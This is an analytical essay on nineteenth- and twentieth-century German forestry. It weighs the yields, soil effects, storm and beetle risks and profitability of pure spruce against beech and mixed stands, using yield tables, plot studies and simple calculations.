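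Comparing the German states may also show the effect of pure conifers. All of them had railways and rising prices, but Saxony went furthest in producing timber, mostly from spruce. Its net revenue per hectare quadrupled between 1830 and 1895, while Baden's rose about two and a half times, and Saxony's choice of trees may well have contributed to this. Yet Württemberg's revenue rose slightly faster than Saxony's, and in 1895 Baden still earned almost as much per hectare as Saxony, although it sold more than half its wood for fuel. Beech is mostly burned as fuel, so Baden was probably growing much more of it than Saxony. A state could evidently earn a high revenue from its forests without concentrating on spruce timber as much as Saxony did.

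A general rise in timber prices did not guarantee any particular owner a larger income, so prices alone may not explain Germany's gains. The yearly yield of France's state forests fell from about 8 million dollars in the 1860s to about 5.5 million in the 1880s, while German income was mostly rising. France's loss of the forests of Alsace and part of Lorraine in 1871 must account for some of that fall.

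### Spruce against beech

German yield tables in 1900 showed clearly which species an owner should plant on bare land for wood or money. The volumes below are yearly averages over a 100-year rotation and exclude thinnings. The land values are the highest each species could reach at 3 percent interest.

| Species | Wood on best land, m³ per hectare a year | Wood on middling land | Value of best land, marks per hectare | Value of middling land |
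|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spruce | 10.8 | 6.9 | 1,720 | 610 |
| Silver fir | 11.1 | 7.1 | 1,620 | 460 |
| Pine | 6.5 | 3.9 | 700 | 130 |
| Beech | 7.4 | 4.9 | 360 | 70 |

Spruce gave over 40 percent more wood than beech on both grades of land, and made the best land nearly five times as valuable. These figures are too high for every species because they assume fully stocked stands and no losses. Most state forests would have had to reduce the land values by 30 to 40 percent. Site classes are also defined separately for each species, so the best land for spruce may not be the best land for beech.

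According to the yield tables, replacing beech with spruce on every hectare of Saxon forest between 1817 and 1893 would have raised yields by roughly 40 to 60 percent, which is the most a change of species could have contributed. Felling rose by 50 percent over that period. But spruce is native to the Saxon mountains and already grew in many of the woods the reformers took over, so much of the rise must have had other causes.

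Silver fir, which is native to much of southern Germany and tolerates deep shade when young, gave slightly more wood than spruce at nearly the same land value. An owner who wanted a high yield had good reason to grow conifers, but could have chosen fir instead of spruce.

Most of spruce's advantage over beech disappears when the wood is measured by weight rather than volume. A cubic metre of dry beech weighs about 0.55 tonnes and a cubic metre of spruce 0.38, so on the best land both species produce about 4.1 tonnes per hectare a year. Heat depends mainly on weight, so beech was about as good a crop as spruce for a household that burned wood. Once coal had taken over much of the fuel market, fewer people wanted beech, but owners of spruce could sell long, straight logs to builders, mines and pulp mills. Coal therefore made the switch to conifers profitable, so coal and monoculture are not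 entirely separate causes.

Not every yield table shows spruce and beech producing equal weights of wood. Pretzsch (2005), in *Diversity and Productivity in Forests*, used more recent tables that include thinnings and found that spruce had produced much more dry weight than beech at 50 years. Spruce was still ahead at 100 years, but by less.

Germany's state forests earned 2 to 3 percent a year on their value, which looks respectable to a follower of Pressler, who judged forests by their return on capital. But governments hardly ever sold state forests, so nobody knew their market price. Valuers usually calculated a forest's value from its yearly income by assuming a return of about 3 percent. A forest valued this way will show a return of about 3 percent regardless of what grows in it.

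### Pure stands and mixtures

Foresters could plant spruce alone or mix it with other trees. The founders of German forestry disagreed about which was better and had few measurements to go on. In 1804 Hartig advised foresters to turn mixtures of conifers and broadleaved trees into pure stands, because he expected the mixtures to grow less. Cotta called the preference for pure stands a harmful prejudice in 1828. He thought that trees with different needs would grow better together and suffer less from insects and storms. In 1886 Gayer claimed that mixed forest gave more and better timber.

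German states began setting up forest research stations in the 1870s, after much of the conversion to conifers had already happened. Their staff laid out permanent plots, measured them every few years, and recorded everything they removed. The first results disappointed advocates of mixed forests. Adam Schwappach in 1912, Eilhard Wiedemann in 1949 and Ernst Assmann in 1970 all found that on many sites pure spruce stands produced far more wood than any mixture.

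Later studies often report that mixtures grow more than expected, which sounds like a contradiction. Usually it is not, because "expected" refers to the average of the two pure stands. Write p₁ and p₂ for what two species produce on their own, m₁ and m₂ for their shares in the mixture, and p for what the mixture produces. The mixture does better than expected if

p > m₁p₁ + m₂p₂

and it beats both pure stands only if p is also greater than the larger of p₁ and p₂.

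Pretzsch gives an example in which a hectare of pure spruce produces 800 tonnes of dry wood over its life and a hectare of pure beech 480. If each species takes half the land and neither affects the other, a hectare of the mixture produces 640 tonnes. If growing together raises this by 10 percent, to 704 tonnes, an ecologist would rightly report a benefit from mixing, but the owner still gets 96 tonnes less than from pure spruce. Mixing would have to raise production by 25 percent to match pure spruce.

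The long record for spruce and beech comes from nine experimental areas with 33 plots, some of which foresters have measured since the early twentieth century. Beech made up 30 to 50 percent of the mixtures, and Pretzsch compared the stands at age 100. On cool, wet, acid ground in southern Bavaria, which suits spruce, the mixture produced as little as 70 percent of what pure spruce did. On warm, dry, chalky ground farther north, it produced up to 130 percent. Beech was more productive than spruce there, and pure beech would have produced even more than the mixture. The effect of the two species on each other was modest, ranging from a loss of 20 percent to a gain of 10 percent. In every study of this pair that Pretzsch had found by 2005, the mixture's yield fell between those of the two pure stands.

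Other pairs do better. Larch needs full light but lets plenty of it through, so spruce can grow underneath. A 1969 study in the Austrian province of Salzburg found that larch and spruce together produced 22 to 28 percent more than pure spruce and 2 to 13 percent more than pure larch. In southern and central Finland, pine and birch together also produced more than either pure stand, by 10 and 14 percent. Experiments with pine and beech in the Dübener Heide, a heath north of Leipzig, gave gains of 7 to 25 percent over the pure stand, depending on the age and structure of the mixture.

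These results matter more for Prussia than for the spruce country. Prussian foresters who planted pure pine on sand often got less wood than they could have, at least where the ground was good enough for beech to grow underneath. In the wet foothills of the Bavarian Alps, pure spruce produced more wood than spruce mixed with beech would have, though adding some larch might have raised the yield further. The yield advantage of the new forests therefore came mainly from choosing a productive species, and much less from keeping other species out.

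Foresters still harvest more wood per hectare from spruce than from beech or pine. In *Nutzung nach Baumartengruppe und Eigentumsart*, a table of fellings from Sachsenforst, Saxony's state forest enterprise, spruce gave 13.3 cubic metres per hectare a year between 2002 and 2012, beech 6.2 and pine 5.2. Fellings are not the same as growth, however, because they also rise when owners clear damaged timber or decide to get rid of a species.

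The plot experiments are also biased. Pretzsch points out that researchers usually abandoned a plot after a calamity and went on measuring the undisturbed ones, so the yields for pure spruce describe stands that survived. This leaves out an advantage of mixtures, which are better at making up for lost trees. In 23 experiments, researchers could thin mixed stands of spruce and beech to half their full density without a significant drop in growth, because the remaining trees filled the gaps. Pure spruce grew less when heavily thinned. In the drought of 1976, spruce on a plot at Schongau in Bavaria grew much less than usual, while the beech among it was far less affected. An owner managing a whole district for a century, including bad years, could expect a smaller advantage from pure spruce than the plots suggest.

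## Did the second generation of spruce grow worse than the first?

Spruce keeps its advantage over beech only if the land keeps its site class. The rising yields of the nineteenth century don't show whether the land did, because nearly all that wood came from a first planted crop or from woods older than the reform. If the second crop grew clearly worse than the first, foresters would also have broken Hartig's promise to future generations.

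### A loss of 20 to 30 percent

Scott takes his figure from *Forestry in the Federal Republic of Germany* (1968), a 52-page survey of the whole country's forestry by Richard Plochmann, a forester at the University of Munich. Plochmann wrote that pure spruce drops one or two site classes over two or three generations, "a production loss of 20 to 30 percent". In the passage Scott quotes, Plochmann treats this as something foresters know from experience and gives no measurements.

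The conversion from site classes to wood is about right. In the yield tables of 1900, spruce produced 36 percent less wood on middling land than on the best land. If middling land is two classes below the best, as in a table with five classes, a drop of one class reduces the yield by about 18 percent.

Plochmann's timing is harder to accept. On an 80-year rotation, land first planted in 1800 would have received its second crop in 1880 and its third in 1960. When Plochmann wrote, hardly any third crop of planted spruce was old enough to grade. He must have been judging mainly by second crops, or by land where people had grown pure spruce before scientific forestry existed.

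Even if his findings held everywhere, the loss would not have made spruce a clearly worse source of wood than beech. The table applies his two percentages to the yields of 1900.

| Wood, m³ per hectare a year | Best land | Middling land |
|---|---|---|
| Spruce, no decline | 10.8 | 6.9 |
| Spruce after a 20% loss | 8.6 | 5.5 |
| Spruce after a 30% loss | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| Beech | 7.4 | 4.9 |

At worst, spruce ends up producing about the same volume of wood as beech, and spruce logs sold for more. So a planner who wanted the most wood or money and saw beech as the only alternative could accept Plochmann's figure and still plant spruce. He would have more reason to regret that choice if silver fir, which initially produced slightly more volume than spruce, would have left the soil in better condition.

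### The Saxon inquiry

The first serious evidence of a decline came from Saxony in the 1920s, when the state's finance ministry commissioned the forest scientist Eilhard Wiedemann to investigate. His study, *Zuwachsrückgang und Wuchsstockungen der Fichte in den mittleren und unteren Höhenlagen* (1925, first published 1923), examined spruce whose growth had slowed or stopped at the middle and lower elevations of the state forests.

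Declining growth means that a stand adds less wood each year than it used to, or less than expected for its age. In a growth stoppage, trees almost stop growing for some years and may later recover. Either can happen in a first crop, so neither alone proves that a second crop is worse than the first.

Evans, a British forester who spent decades studying whether plantations keep up their yields, reports in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry* that significant areas of second- and third-rotation spruce were growing poorly and looked unhealthy. People blamed needle-eating insects, air pollution, monoculture and intensive management in general. Evans concludes that much of the trouble came from planting spruce on unsuitable land. He places the stands in "lower Saxony", which is easy to confuse with the northwestern state of Lower Saxony, but Wiedemann was writing about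 the lower-lying forests of Saxony, in the east.

The ages of these stands limited what anyone could conclude in 1923. If a spruce was planted in 1817, when the new Saxon management began, and felled at 80, its successor was planted in 1897 and was 26 years old when Wiedemann's study came out. Some second crops were older because storms had flattened whole tracts in the 1860s, but most must have been young. Where a third crop was growing, the first dated from before the reform.

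Foresters can grade a young stand by its height, but the grade is less reliable if the stand started badly. *Evidence of productivity changes*, a later review by Evans for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, reports that early estimates for crops with rotations of more than 40 years in temperate countries have tended to be too low. A second crop that was poor at 26 years might therefore have become tolerable by 80.

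Saxon foresters also planted spruce below the mountains, outside its natural range, as Beck (2014) notes in *Herkunftstypische Zuwachsreaktionen auf Witterungsstress*. Wiedemann studied the middle and lower elevations, where spruce was most likely to grow poorly, so his results are weak evidence about spruce in the mountains or in Germany as a whole.

The reports of decline spread abroad nonetheless, and the US Department of Agriculture had the study translated in 1936. In *On the sustainable productivity of planted forests*, Powers (1999) traces the belief that conifer monocultures degrade the soil to such reports, and regards it as dogma. Wiedemann himself did not reject pure spruce outright. He published a standard yield table for it, and his 1949 plot results favoured it over mixtures on many sites.

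### How spruce could wear out its soil

Plochmann's claim still has a plausible mechanism. Spruce needles are acidic and tough, so fungi and soil animals break them down slowly. In a cool, wet place the needles pile up as raw humus, a mat of half-rotted litter that lies on top of the mineral soil instead of mixing with it. Roots cannot use the nutrients in the mat until it rots. The problem is worst on soils already short of calcium and other bases, which neutralise acid. German foresters took the problem seriously enough that the Göttingen professor Wittich (1952) set out new ways of dealing with raw humus in *Der heutige Stand unseres Wissens vom Humus*.

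Trees also make their litter poorer by taking nutrients back before they drop their needles. Powers measured this in ponderosa pine plantations in California. Once the crowns covered at least 90 percent of the ground, the trees withdrew roughly 60 percent of the nitrogen from their old needles, and the rest was in compounds that are hard for microbes to break down. The trees also withdrew about 80 percent of the phosphorus, but the calcium stayed in the needles.

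After the crowns close, this recycling can meet between half and two-thirds of a plantation's yearly need for nitrogen and phosphorus. A young stand still building its crowns has to get far more from the soil, so a second crop planted in soil with little available nitrogen would suffer most in its early decades.

A simple calculation shows how much nitrogen a mat of needles could hold. Suppose 3 tonnes of litter fall on a hectare of spruce each year and contain 36 kilograms of nitrogen. The mat stops growing when as much rots each year as falls, so

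weight of the mat = yearly litter / fraction that rots each year

The mat levels off at 30 tonnes if a tenth of it rots each year, and at 75 tonnes if only 4 percent does. If both mats contain the same percentage of nitrogen, the thicker one holds 540 kilograms more nitrogen, as much as fifteen years of litter contains. The thicker mat comes within 5 percent of its final weight after about 75 years, close to one rotation of spruce.

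The first crop can therefore grow partly on nitrogen that the earlier forest left in the soil, while moving that nitrogen into the mat, so the second crop starts with less. But once the mat has stopped growing, it releases as much nitrogen each year as it receives. Slow decay alone would cause one large loss of available nitrogen, mostly during the first crop, and would not reduce the yield by another quarter with every rotation. Clear-cutting also frees some of the nitrogen, because sun reaches the ground and the mat rots faster, although rain may wash part of it away before the seedlings can use it.

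The loss of calcium and magnesium is harder to reverse. Acid water carries them below the roots, and loggers remove more in the timber. Unless someone spreads lime, the soil regains them only slowly, from weathering rock, dust and rain. If spruce does lasting damage to the soil's chemistry, this loss is a more likely cause than locked-up nitrogen.

Most spruce roots also lie near the surface, so the trees make little use of water and minerals farther down. The first crop may do better because its roots can follow channels left by oak and beech roots.

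### Wet clay

Those channels probably explain the best-documented cases of what foresters called spruce sickness. According to Powers, Krauss and colleagues in 1939 and Holmsgaard and colleagues in 1961 traced it to badly drained lowlands with heavy clay soils. As the old root channels gradually filled, water could no longer drain through the clay. Waterlogged soil in wet seasons kept the spruce roots close to the surface, where they dried out in a drought. On better-drained land, the sickness either did not appear or appeared only where earlier use had degraded the soil.

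Powers thinks a modern forester would call this planting on the wrong site. That is probably true, but it excuses the planners too much. The first crop grew well on this clay, and a forester who judged the land by the height of those trees would have given it a good site class. The land then got worse because shallow-rooted trees had replaced deep-rooted ones. This is close to Scott's account, in which the first crop lived off what earlier trees had left in the soil, though here they had left good drainage rather than fertility.

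On such land the planners failed by their own standards, because they counted on a yield that the site could not sustain under spruce. But this explanation applies only to heavy, wet soils, so it cannot support a claim of a general loss of 20 to 30 percent.

The botanist Graebner, in *Dickenwachstum und Stockfäule*, thought the most drastic interference with a forest was to replace its natural stand with trees foreign to the site, or even to the region. His examples included large parts of the northwestern lowlands, where foresters had replaced broadleaved trees with conifers. Planting an unsuitable species in a mixture may spread the risk, but it does not make the species suit the site. Evidence that spruce failed on wet clay is therefore only partly evidence against growing it alone, because it is also evidence against choosing spruce for that soil.

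### Rakes, smoke and dry summers

Litter raking can cause a decline that seems to be caused by spruce. In the calculation above, a villager who took all the litter would remove 36 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare each year. In 25 years he would remove as much as the thick mat of needles holds. Because he would take the litter to his fields, its nitrogen would not return to the trees when it decayed. Raking also removes calcium and magnesium and exposes the soil to sun and rain.

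Raking also removes the raw humus, which helps investigators tell whether raking or spruce is to blame for poor growth. A nutrient-starved stand growing over a deep mat of needles is more likely to be suffering from their slow decay. If the ground is nearly bare and the villagers have a long record of raking, spruce is less likely to be the cause. From about 1920, foresters in the heavily raked Upper Palatinate were developing treatments with lime, fertiliser, soil cultivation and nitrogen-fixing plants, so they probably did not expect a change of species to be enough.

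When villagers stopped raking also affects any comparison between generations. If they raked heavily under the first spruce crop, the second began on poorer soil, and a forester might wrongly blame the spruce. But if they had raked the old woodland and stopped when the state planted spruce, the soil was recovering during the first crop, which could hide damage from the spruce.

Past farming also confuses the comparison. Some spruce was planted on old fields, and people grew food on some clearings between tree crops. A first crop of spruce may therefore differ from a neighbouring second crop because of how the land was farmed. In a review of the European research that Powers summarises, Stone concluded in 1975 that many reported declines were more mythical than real. Stone attributed the real declines to earlier land use, farming between tree crops, and decades of litter gathering.

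Saxony's forests were also exposed to coal smoke from its industry. Sulphur from smoke injures needles directly. It also acidifies the soil and washes out magnesium and calcium, the same effects attributed to acid litter. Yellow needles are often a sign of magnesium shortage, and NW-FVA (2023), a forest research institute for northwestern Germany, reports that yellowing has become clearly less common since the mid-1990s. It attributes this to owners spreading lime containing magnesium and to falling sulphur emissions. Spruce litter kept falling throughout those years, so it cannot have been the only cause of the shortage.

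Drought makes the comparison especially difficult because it affects tree height, which foresters use to grade land. Spiecker found in *Growth dynamics in a changing environment* that spruce growth varies with rainfall and temperature, and that hot, dry growing seasons slow it and kill more trees. In the Solling hills of Lower Saxony, researchers built roofs beneath the canopy of a 60-year-old spruce stand to keep out the summer rain. Height growth responded more distinctly than diameter growth. A series of dry summers can therefore make a stand look, at least for a time, as though it is growing on worse soil.

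Spruce may still have contributed to the fall in growth, because poor drainage, raking, smoke and drought can all make a stand more sensitive to the effects of acid litter and shallow roots. But a decline in a low-lying, smoky and formerly raked Saxon forest is weak evidence that spruce alone would lower yields elsewhere.

### What later reviews found

Evans, who reviewed declines of this kind around the world for FAO, writes that investigations after the 1920s did not confirm an extensive problem in Germany. Denmark, the Netherlands and the Landes region of France had local declines, but neither their size nor their extent seemed alarming. In Britain, most second crops grew as well as the first or better. On poor British uplands, the first crop of Sitka spruce needed phosphate fertiliser to get started, but the second crop did not need more.

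Stone's review supports the same conclusion. Where foresters had kept detailed records, growth was generally greater in the second generation. This comparison is better evidence than a forester's impression that the old trees had been finer, because it uses measurements.

Few measurements exist, however. Evans counted only four major studies worldwide with data on how yields changed over successive rotations. Records get lost between crops, measurement methods change, and researchers often cannot find the exact location of an old plot. Most comparisons also began because someone suspected a decline, so the older literature gives too much weight to places with problems. Evans takes the lack of reports from elsewhere as a sign that managers were not seeing obvious declines. That is reasonable for a loss of 30 percent, but a manager could easily miss a loss of 10 percent over a century.

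Both Evans and Powers favour plantation forestry, and Powers calls planted forests the best hope for meeting the world's demand for wood. Their conclusions still deserve more weight than Plochmann's sentence, because both writers distinguish between cases and look for causes. Evans also revised his own view. His early observations of pine in Swaziland suggested a general decline between the first and second crops, but when he compared more than a hundred matched plots in 1978, he found few statistically significant declines.

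### Pine in South Australia

Growth can fall sharply from one generation of trees to the next. Foresters in South Australia planted radiata pine, a fast-growing Californian species, on former scrubland from about 1920, with rotations of roughly 35 years. In 1966 Andrew Keeves compared maps of the yield classes in the first and second crops on sandy soils in two forest reserves. In the second crop, the best class had nearly disappeared, and most areas had fallen by at least one class. Powers puts the fall in average yearly growth there at 30 to 60 percent. Evans gives an average of about 30 percent across the state.

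This looks very much like Plochmann's claim, with better data, but the main cause turned out to be the burning of branches and other debris after felling, rather than the pine itself. Burning destroyed organic matter. Weeds then invaded, the sandy soil dried out, and less nitrogen became available to the young trees.

Squire and colleagues tested the explanation in 1985 by comparing matched plots and reconstructing how individual trees had grown. When foresters left the debris and litter on the ground, young second-crop trees grew faster than the first crop had. Smethurst and Nambiar got similar results in 1990 with weed control and nitrogen fertiliser. By then, changes in practice had eliminated the decline, and later crops grew substantially better than the first, partly because foresters also planted better stock.

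The foresters grew pure pine throughout, so growth can fall between generations even if a monoculture would have been sustainable under gentler treatment. The parallel with Germany is strongest where villagers raked up the litter or foresters cleared away every branch. It is weaker on wet clay, where leaving branches on the ground would not have reopened the drainage channels.

Chinese fir shows how much growth can decline when the same treatment is repeated. Evans reports a drop of about 10 percent from the first to the second crop in subtropical China, and up to a further 40 percent from the second to the third. Workers there commonly removed whole trees and nearly all the organic matter, then burned what remained. German spruce was not usually treated so roughly, but the Chinese figures show that repeated crops are not always harmless.

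### Faster growth across Europe

Forest growth rose in most of Europe during the twentieth century. If spruce had been steadily exhausting German soils, one might expect growth to have fallen. Evans cites a 1996 survey of twelve countries, edited by Spiecker and colleagues, in which many forests were growing faster than in the past. The likely reasons include more carbon dioxide and nitrogen in the air, better planting stock, and the end of litter raking.

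Pretzsch, Ammer and colleagues (2020), in *Zuwachsniveau, Zuwachstrend und episodische Zuwachseinbrüche*, measured recent growth at 18 places in Germany. At each, they compared a pure stand of each of two species with a mixed stand of both, all of similar age and on similar ground. Five places had spruce and beech. They cored 15 to 20 trees of each species in each plot and used the rings to reconstruct the whole stand's growth over about 20 years up to 2017. They compared this growth with the yield-table figures for stands of that age and site class.

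Pure spruce grew 5 percent faster than in a yield table from 1963, which was not a statistically significant difference, and 39 percent faster than in Wiedemann's table of 1936/42. The results differ because the 1963 table gives these stands about a third more growth than Wiedemann's. The other species exceeded their own tables by more: beech by about 50 percent, pine by 51 to 66 percent and oak by 77 percent.

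Drought interrupted the years of good growth. In the worst year of the period, growth in pure spruce fell 22 percent below the 1963 yield table, though it was still 5 percent above Wiedemann's. Growth in pure oak stayed 33 percent above its own table even in its worst year. Since 2018, low-lying spruce in Saxony and Thuringia has been dying across whole areas, according to Waldwissen's *Risiken und Chancen der Fichte in den Mittelgebirgen Thüringens und Sachsens*.

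The 39 percent is hard to reconcile with the idea that German spruce as a whole had collapsed by its second or third generation. But it answers Plochmann less directly than it seems to, because Pretzsch and colleagues assigned each stand to a site class by its present height and compared it with the table for that class. If a second crop had dropped from the best site class to the next one down, they would have compared it with the lower class, and it could have grown well above that part of the table while still growing worse than the first crop.

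The sample was also small and favourable. All the spruce stands were on medium to good sites and ranked in the upper half of the table by height, and the researchers chose fully stocked plots. They did not compare first crops with second crops. The results show that healthy spruce can grow fast under present conditions, but provide little evidence about land where it did badly or died.

### Could the air be hiding the damage?

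Nitrogen from farms, traffic and power stations reaches forests in rain and dust. At the long-running wheat experiment at Rothamsted in England, the supply from the air has reached 30 kilograms per hectare a year, close to the 36 kilograms calculated above for a year's litter. If German spruce received a similar amount, it could make up for much of the nitrogen that raking had removed or raw humus had locked away.

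Nitrogen cannot replace calcium or magnesium, and too much of it can acidify the soil further. Carbon dioxide helps trees grow, and warmer springs lengthen their growing season, but warmer summers can leave spruce short of water. So a forest may grow faster for several decades while its soil becomes poorer in some respects and its trees more vulnerable to drought.

Write s for the fraction of growth that a second crop loses because of damage to the soil, and a for the fraction it gains from everything else that has changed. Then

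growth of second crop / growth of first crop = (1 − s)(1 + a)

If soil damage cuts growth by 25 percent and better growing conditions then raise it by 33 percent, the second crop grows as fast as the first. A forester with good records would correctly find no decline in the harvest but would miss the damage to the soil.

This forester has not failed by Hartig's standard, since the later generation gets as much as the earlier one, but he has failed by Cotta's, because the soil is worse. A planner who wanted as much wood as possible also fell short, because trees on undamaged soil could have used the same nitrogen and carbon dioxide to grow a third more.

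Height has become a less reliable guide for the same reason. Pretzsch and colleagues note that stands now reach a given size at an earlier age, although the relationship between a stand's height and its volume has hardly changed. A forester who estimates site class from height and age may therefore mistake the effect of changes in the air for an improvement in the land.

### What would settle it

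The most useful comparison would be between adjacent first and second crops of spruce, on the same kind of soil and at the same age. Both would get the same weather, carbon dioxide and nitrogen, so *a* in the formula would largely cancel out. The stands would also need the same history of raking and farming, which is difficult to find in Germany, and trees of the same genetic stock. A neighbouring plot of beech or mixed forest would show whether the soil had changed under spruce in particular.

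Even this design could miss damage if nitrogen helps the poorer soil more than the richer one. Researchers would also have to measure the soil, especially its calcium, magnesium and drainage, and compare it with samples from before the first crop. They could also add the missing nutrient and see whether growth recovers. Klädtke's *Düngungsversuch Fichte 337 Pfalzgrafenweiler* describes trials from the 1950s and 1960s in which Württemberg's forest research station tested whether fertiliser would speed up growth on nitrogen-poor sites. A strong response would show that a lack of nitrogen was limiting growth, but not whether spruce, litter raking or the original rock had caused the shortage.

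The closest thing to a full record comes from Evans's plots in Swaziland, where pine takes only 15 to 17 years from planting to felling. He measured second and third crops on the same ground, without fertiliser. On the granite soils that cover most of the forest, the third crop held 11 percent more wood per hectare than the second. On a smaller area of phosphate-poor soil, growth had fallen between the first and second crops but did not fall again. Some of the third crop probably came from better stock, and a severe drought reduced its growth, so the record does not perfectly isolate the effect of the soil.

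Evans could follow three generations of trees in one career. With spruce on a 100-year rotation, a forester who started measuring a new plantation in 1900 would need successors to finish measuring the second crop in 2100.

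## Did storms, insects and drought take back the gains?

Many stands in the second crop never reached their planned felling age, and yield tables and research plots mostly describe the stands that survived. To work out what an owner got from a whole district over a century, we have to allow for the trees that wind, snow, insects and drought killed early. Foresters call the unplanned cutting of such trees salvage felling. A forest with a lot of salvage felling may grow fast and still miss the goal of an even yearly supply of timber.

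### Why pure spruce is exposed

Spruce keeps its needles in winter, when the worst gales blow, so it catches more wind than a bare beech. Its shallow roots hold poorly, especially in wet ground. In an even-aged stand, the crowns are all at about the same height and the trees have sheltered one another since planting, so those in the middle grow tall and thin. When a gale or a felling opens a gap, the trees along its edge face the full wind without the stout stems they would have grown in the open.

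The spruce bark beetle can then breed in the fallen spruce. The beetles bore into the bark, and their larvae eat the living layer beneath it. A healthy tree can drown the first attackers in resin, but a fallen tree cannot, and a tree short of water produces too little. In a warm summer the beetles may produce two or three generations and become numerous enough to overwhelm healthy trees as well. In a mixed wood, many of the neighbouring trees are species the beetles cannot use.

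Nun moth caterpillars eat pine and some broadleaved trees as well as spruce. But a spruce that loses all its needles usually dies, while a beech that loses its leaves usually grows new ones.

Planting spruce below its natural altitude makes most of these problems worse, because the lowlands are warmer and often drier. *Der Wald in Deutschland*, the Thünen-Institut's report on the 2022 national forest inventory, describes spruce as an upland tree.

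### Gales, moths and beetles

Storms flattened parts of the Saxon forests in 1866 and 1868, but insects caused a larger disaster farther east. Between the 1840s and the 1860s, nun moths and the bark beetles that followed them killed well over 100 million cubic metres of timber in East Prussia, Poland and western Russia. Much of this was on the Russian side, where planted spruce was rare. Spruce can therefore die over huge areas even where nobody has planted it, so the outbreak is poor evidence against monoculture in particular.

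In early 1990 a series of gales, including Vivian and Wiebke, blew down roughly 70 million cubic metres of timber in Germany, more than the country now fells in a year. Foresters needed more than a year to clear it. On 26 December 1999 the storm Lothar blew down about 30 million cubic metres in Baden-Württemberg alone, around three times what the state felled in 2025.

Salvage became a routine part of the harvest. *Mixed Forests reconsidered* (Knoke, Stimm and colleagues, 2005) reports that 43 percent of the timber harvested in the Bavarian state forests between 1990 and 2001 was cut after natural damage. The Thünen-Institut puts the share for Germany as a whole at almost 75 percent in 2020, when foresters salvaged 60.1 million cubic metres, the most since the series began in 1990. The share fell to 45 percent in 2024 and 22 percent in 2025, calculated from federal statistics office figures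 reported in osna.fm's *German Timber Harvest Drops Significantly, Led by Sharp Decline in Damage Wood*. These records start too late to show whether the first planted crops suffered less.

These shares overstate the wood that owners lost. A forester who has to take 43 of every 100 cubic metres from damaged stands can leave healthy trees elsewhere to fell later, so the total harvest may hardly change. But owners still lose, because some of the damaged trees were still growing fast, broken timber sells for less, and clearing it costs more. The forester also no longer chooses what to cut. The Thünen-Institut reports that from the winter of 2017/18, German foresters felled almost nothing but damaged timber and put off tending other stands.

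### Felling into the wind

The planners designed their forests to reduce gale damage. Most severe storms in Germany come from the west, so foresters planned fellings in sequence from east to west. The oldest stand then always had younger ones to windward, and their crowns rose towards it like a sloping roof, so the wind passed over. Each felling from the west would have exposed previously sheltered trees to the next storm.

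Where a stand would lose its shelter too early, foresters could cut a narrow strip along its border decades beforehand, while its trees were young enough to grow strong roots and low branches on the open side. Saxon planners favoured many short felling sequences over a few long ones, because keeping to the order of a long sequence meant felling some stands too young and others too old.

Planners also kept reserves of standing timber. Suppose a forest of 100 hectares in good order holds 30,000 cubic metres and grows 600 a year, and a gale throws 3,000, which is five years' felling. If growth stays the same and the owner allows 50 years to rebuild the stock, Heyer's formula gives a yearly felling of

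600 + (27,000 − 30,000) / 50 = 540

cubic metres. The owner has sold five years' timber at once, probably cheaply, and must now take a tenth less for decades. If he had kept an extra 3,000 cubic metres standing, he could have gone on felling 600.

Such a reserve is expensive. At 10 marks a cubic metre, it ties up 30,000 marks. At 3 percent, that money would earn 900 marks a year, compared with 6,000 from the forest's regular felling. The trees gain some value as they grow, but old trees often gain less than 3 percent a year. An owner who wanted the highest return on capital would therefore keep little or no reserve, while one who wanted an even flow of timber would have good reason to pay for it.

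A reserve of old spruce can also blow down in the same gale as the rest of the forest. The Thünen-Institut warns that a high growing stock raises the risk of damage, above all from wind, in forests rich in spruce. Felling sequences gave better protection, but only against wind from the expected direction, and they did not stop beetles. They also needed an orderly pattern of ages, which a single bad storm could ruin for a whole rotation.

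### What half a percent a year costs

A small yearly risk adds up over the life of a tree. If a stand has a chance h of being destroyed in any year, the chance that it reaches age T is

(1 − h)^T

With a yearly risk of destruction of 0.5 percent, 67 percent of stands survive to 80 years, compared with 85 percent at a risk of 0.2 percent. If spruce has the higher risk and beech the lower, and a destroyed stand brings in nothing, mature spruce must be worth about 1.27 times as much as mature beech for one crop of each to have the same expected revenue.

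This underestimates the return from spruce, because owners usually sell at least some of the damaged wood. Between 2012 and 2022 they used 86 percent of it by volume, according to the Thünen-Institut. If every destroyed stand brought in half the value of a mature one, spruce would need to be worth only 1.11 times as much. That figure is slightly too low, because a stand that dies at age 20 contains hardly any wood worth selling.

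An owner who replants at once loses only the years the dead trees had been growing, not the rest of the 80 years. Over many rotations, the break-even figure falls to about 1.13, assuming no salvage and excluding planting costs.

Applying these losses to the yield tables of 1900 would reduce spruce's lead over beech in wood production from 46 to about 29 percent on the best land, and from 41 to 24 percent on middling land. So storms and insects on this scale would take back a good part of the gain, but not all of it.

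The outcome is much closer if the soil also gets worse. If Plochmann was right that growth falls by 20 percent, spruce and beech would be roughly level on both grades of land. With a loss of 30 percent, spruce would fall behind. Neither kind of damage alone makes spruce the wrong choice for a planner who wants the most wood, but the two together could.

### Did spruce still pay?

The comparison is different in money than in wood, because spruce earns more per cubic metre than beech and earns it sooner. Knoke and colleagues compared a hectare of each species over 100 years, discounting to the day of planting at a low interest rate of 2 percent. Assuming no risk, the spruce was worth 5,800 euros after planting and other costs, and the beech 2,750.

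Cheaper planting explains 1,000 euros of the 3,050-euro gap, since spruce cost 2,000 euros to plant and beech 3,000. At the end of the century the spruce brought in 33,200 euros and the beech 27,400, but discounted to the start at 2 percent, that difference explains only about 785 euros more. Most of the remaining 1,265 euros must come from the spruce thinnings, which an owner can sell decades before felling the whole stand.

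Knoke and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations with random damage and changing timber prices. Spruce had a 75 percent chance of surviving to age 100, or a yearly risk of about 0.29 percent. A destroyed stand earned half of what the owner had expected it to earn at that point. They took that figure from an earlier study of actual losses.

| Per hectare, at 2% interest | Spruce | Beech |
|---|---|---|
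| Present value without risk | €5,800 | €2,750 |
| Income in year 100, without risk | €33,200 | €27,400 |
| Average income in year 100, with risk | €24,500 | €24,400 |

Damage eliminated spruce's advantage at the final harvest, but spruce was still worth 1.7 times as much as beech overall, compared with 2.1 times without damage. Its remaining advantage came from cheap planting and early income. Both matter more at a higher interest rate, so the Saxon planners, who used 3 percent, would have found spruce even more attractive.

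Dieter's *Land expectation values for spruce and beech* (2001) reports a similar result, using growth and survival data from a region of southern Germany. Spruce remained more profitable than beech even though it was noticeably less likely to survive, especially at higher ages. But the most profitable rotation fell from 90 years to 80.

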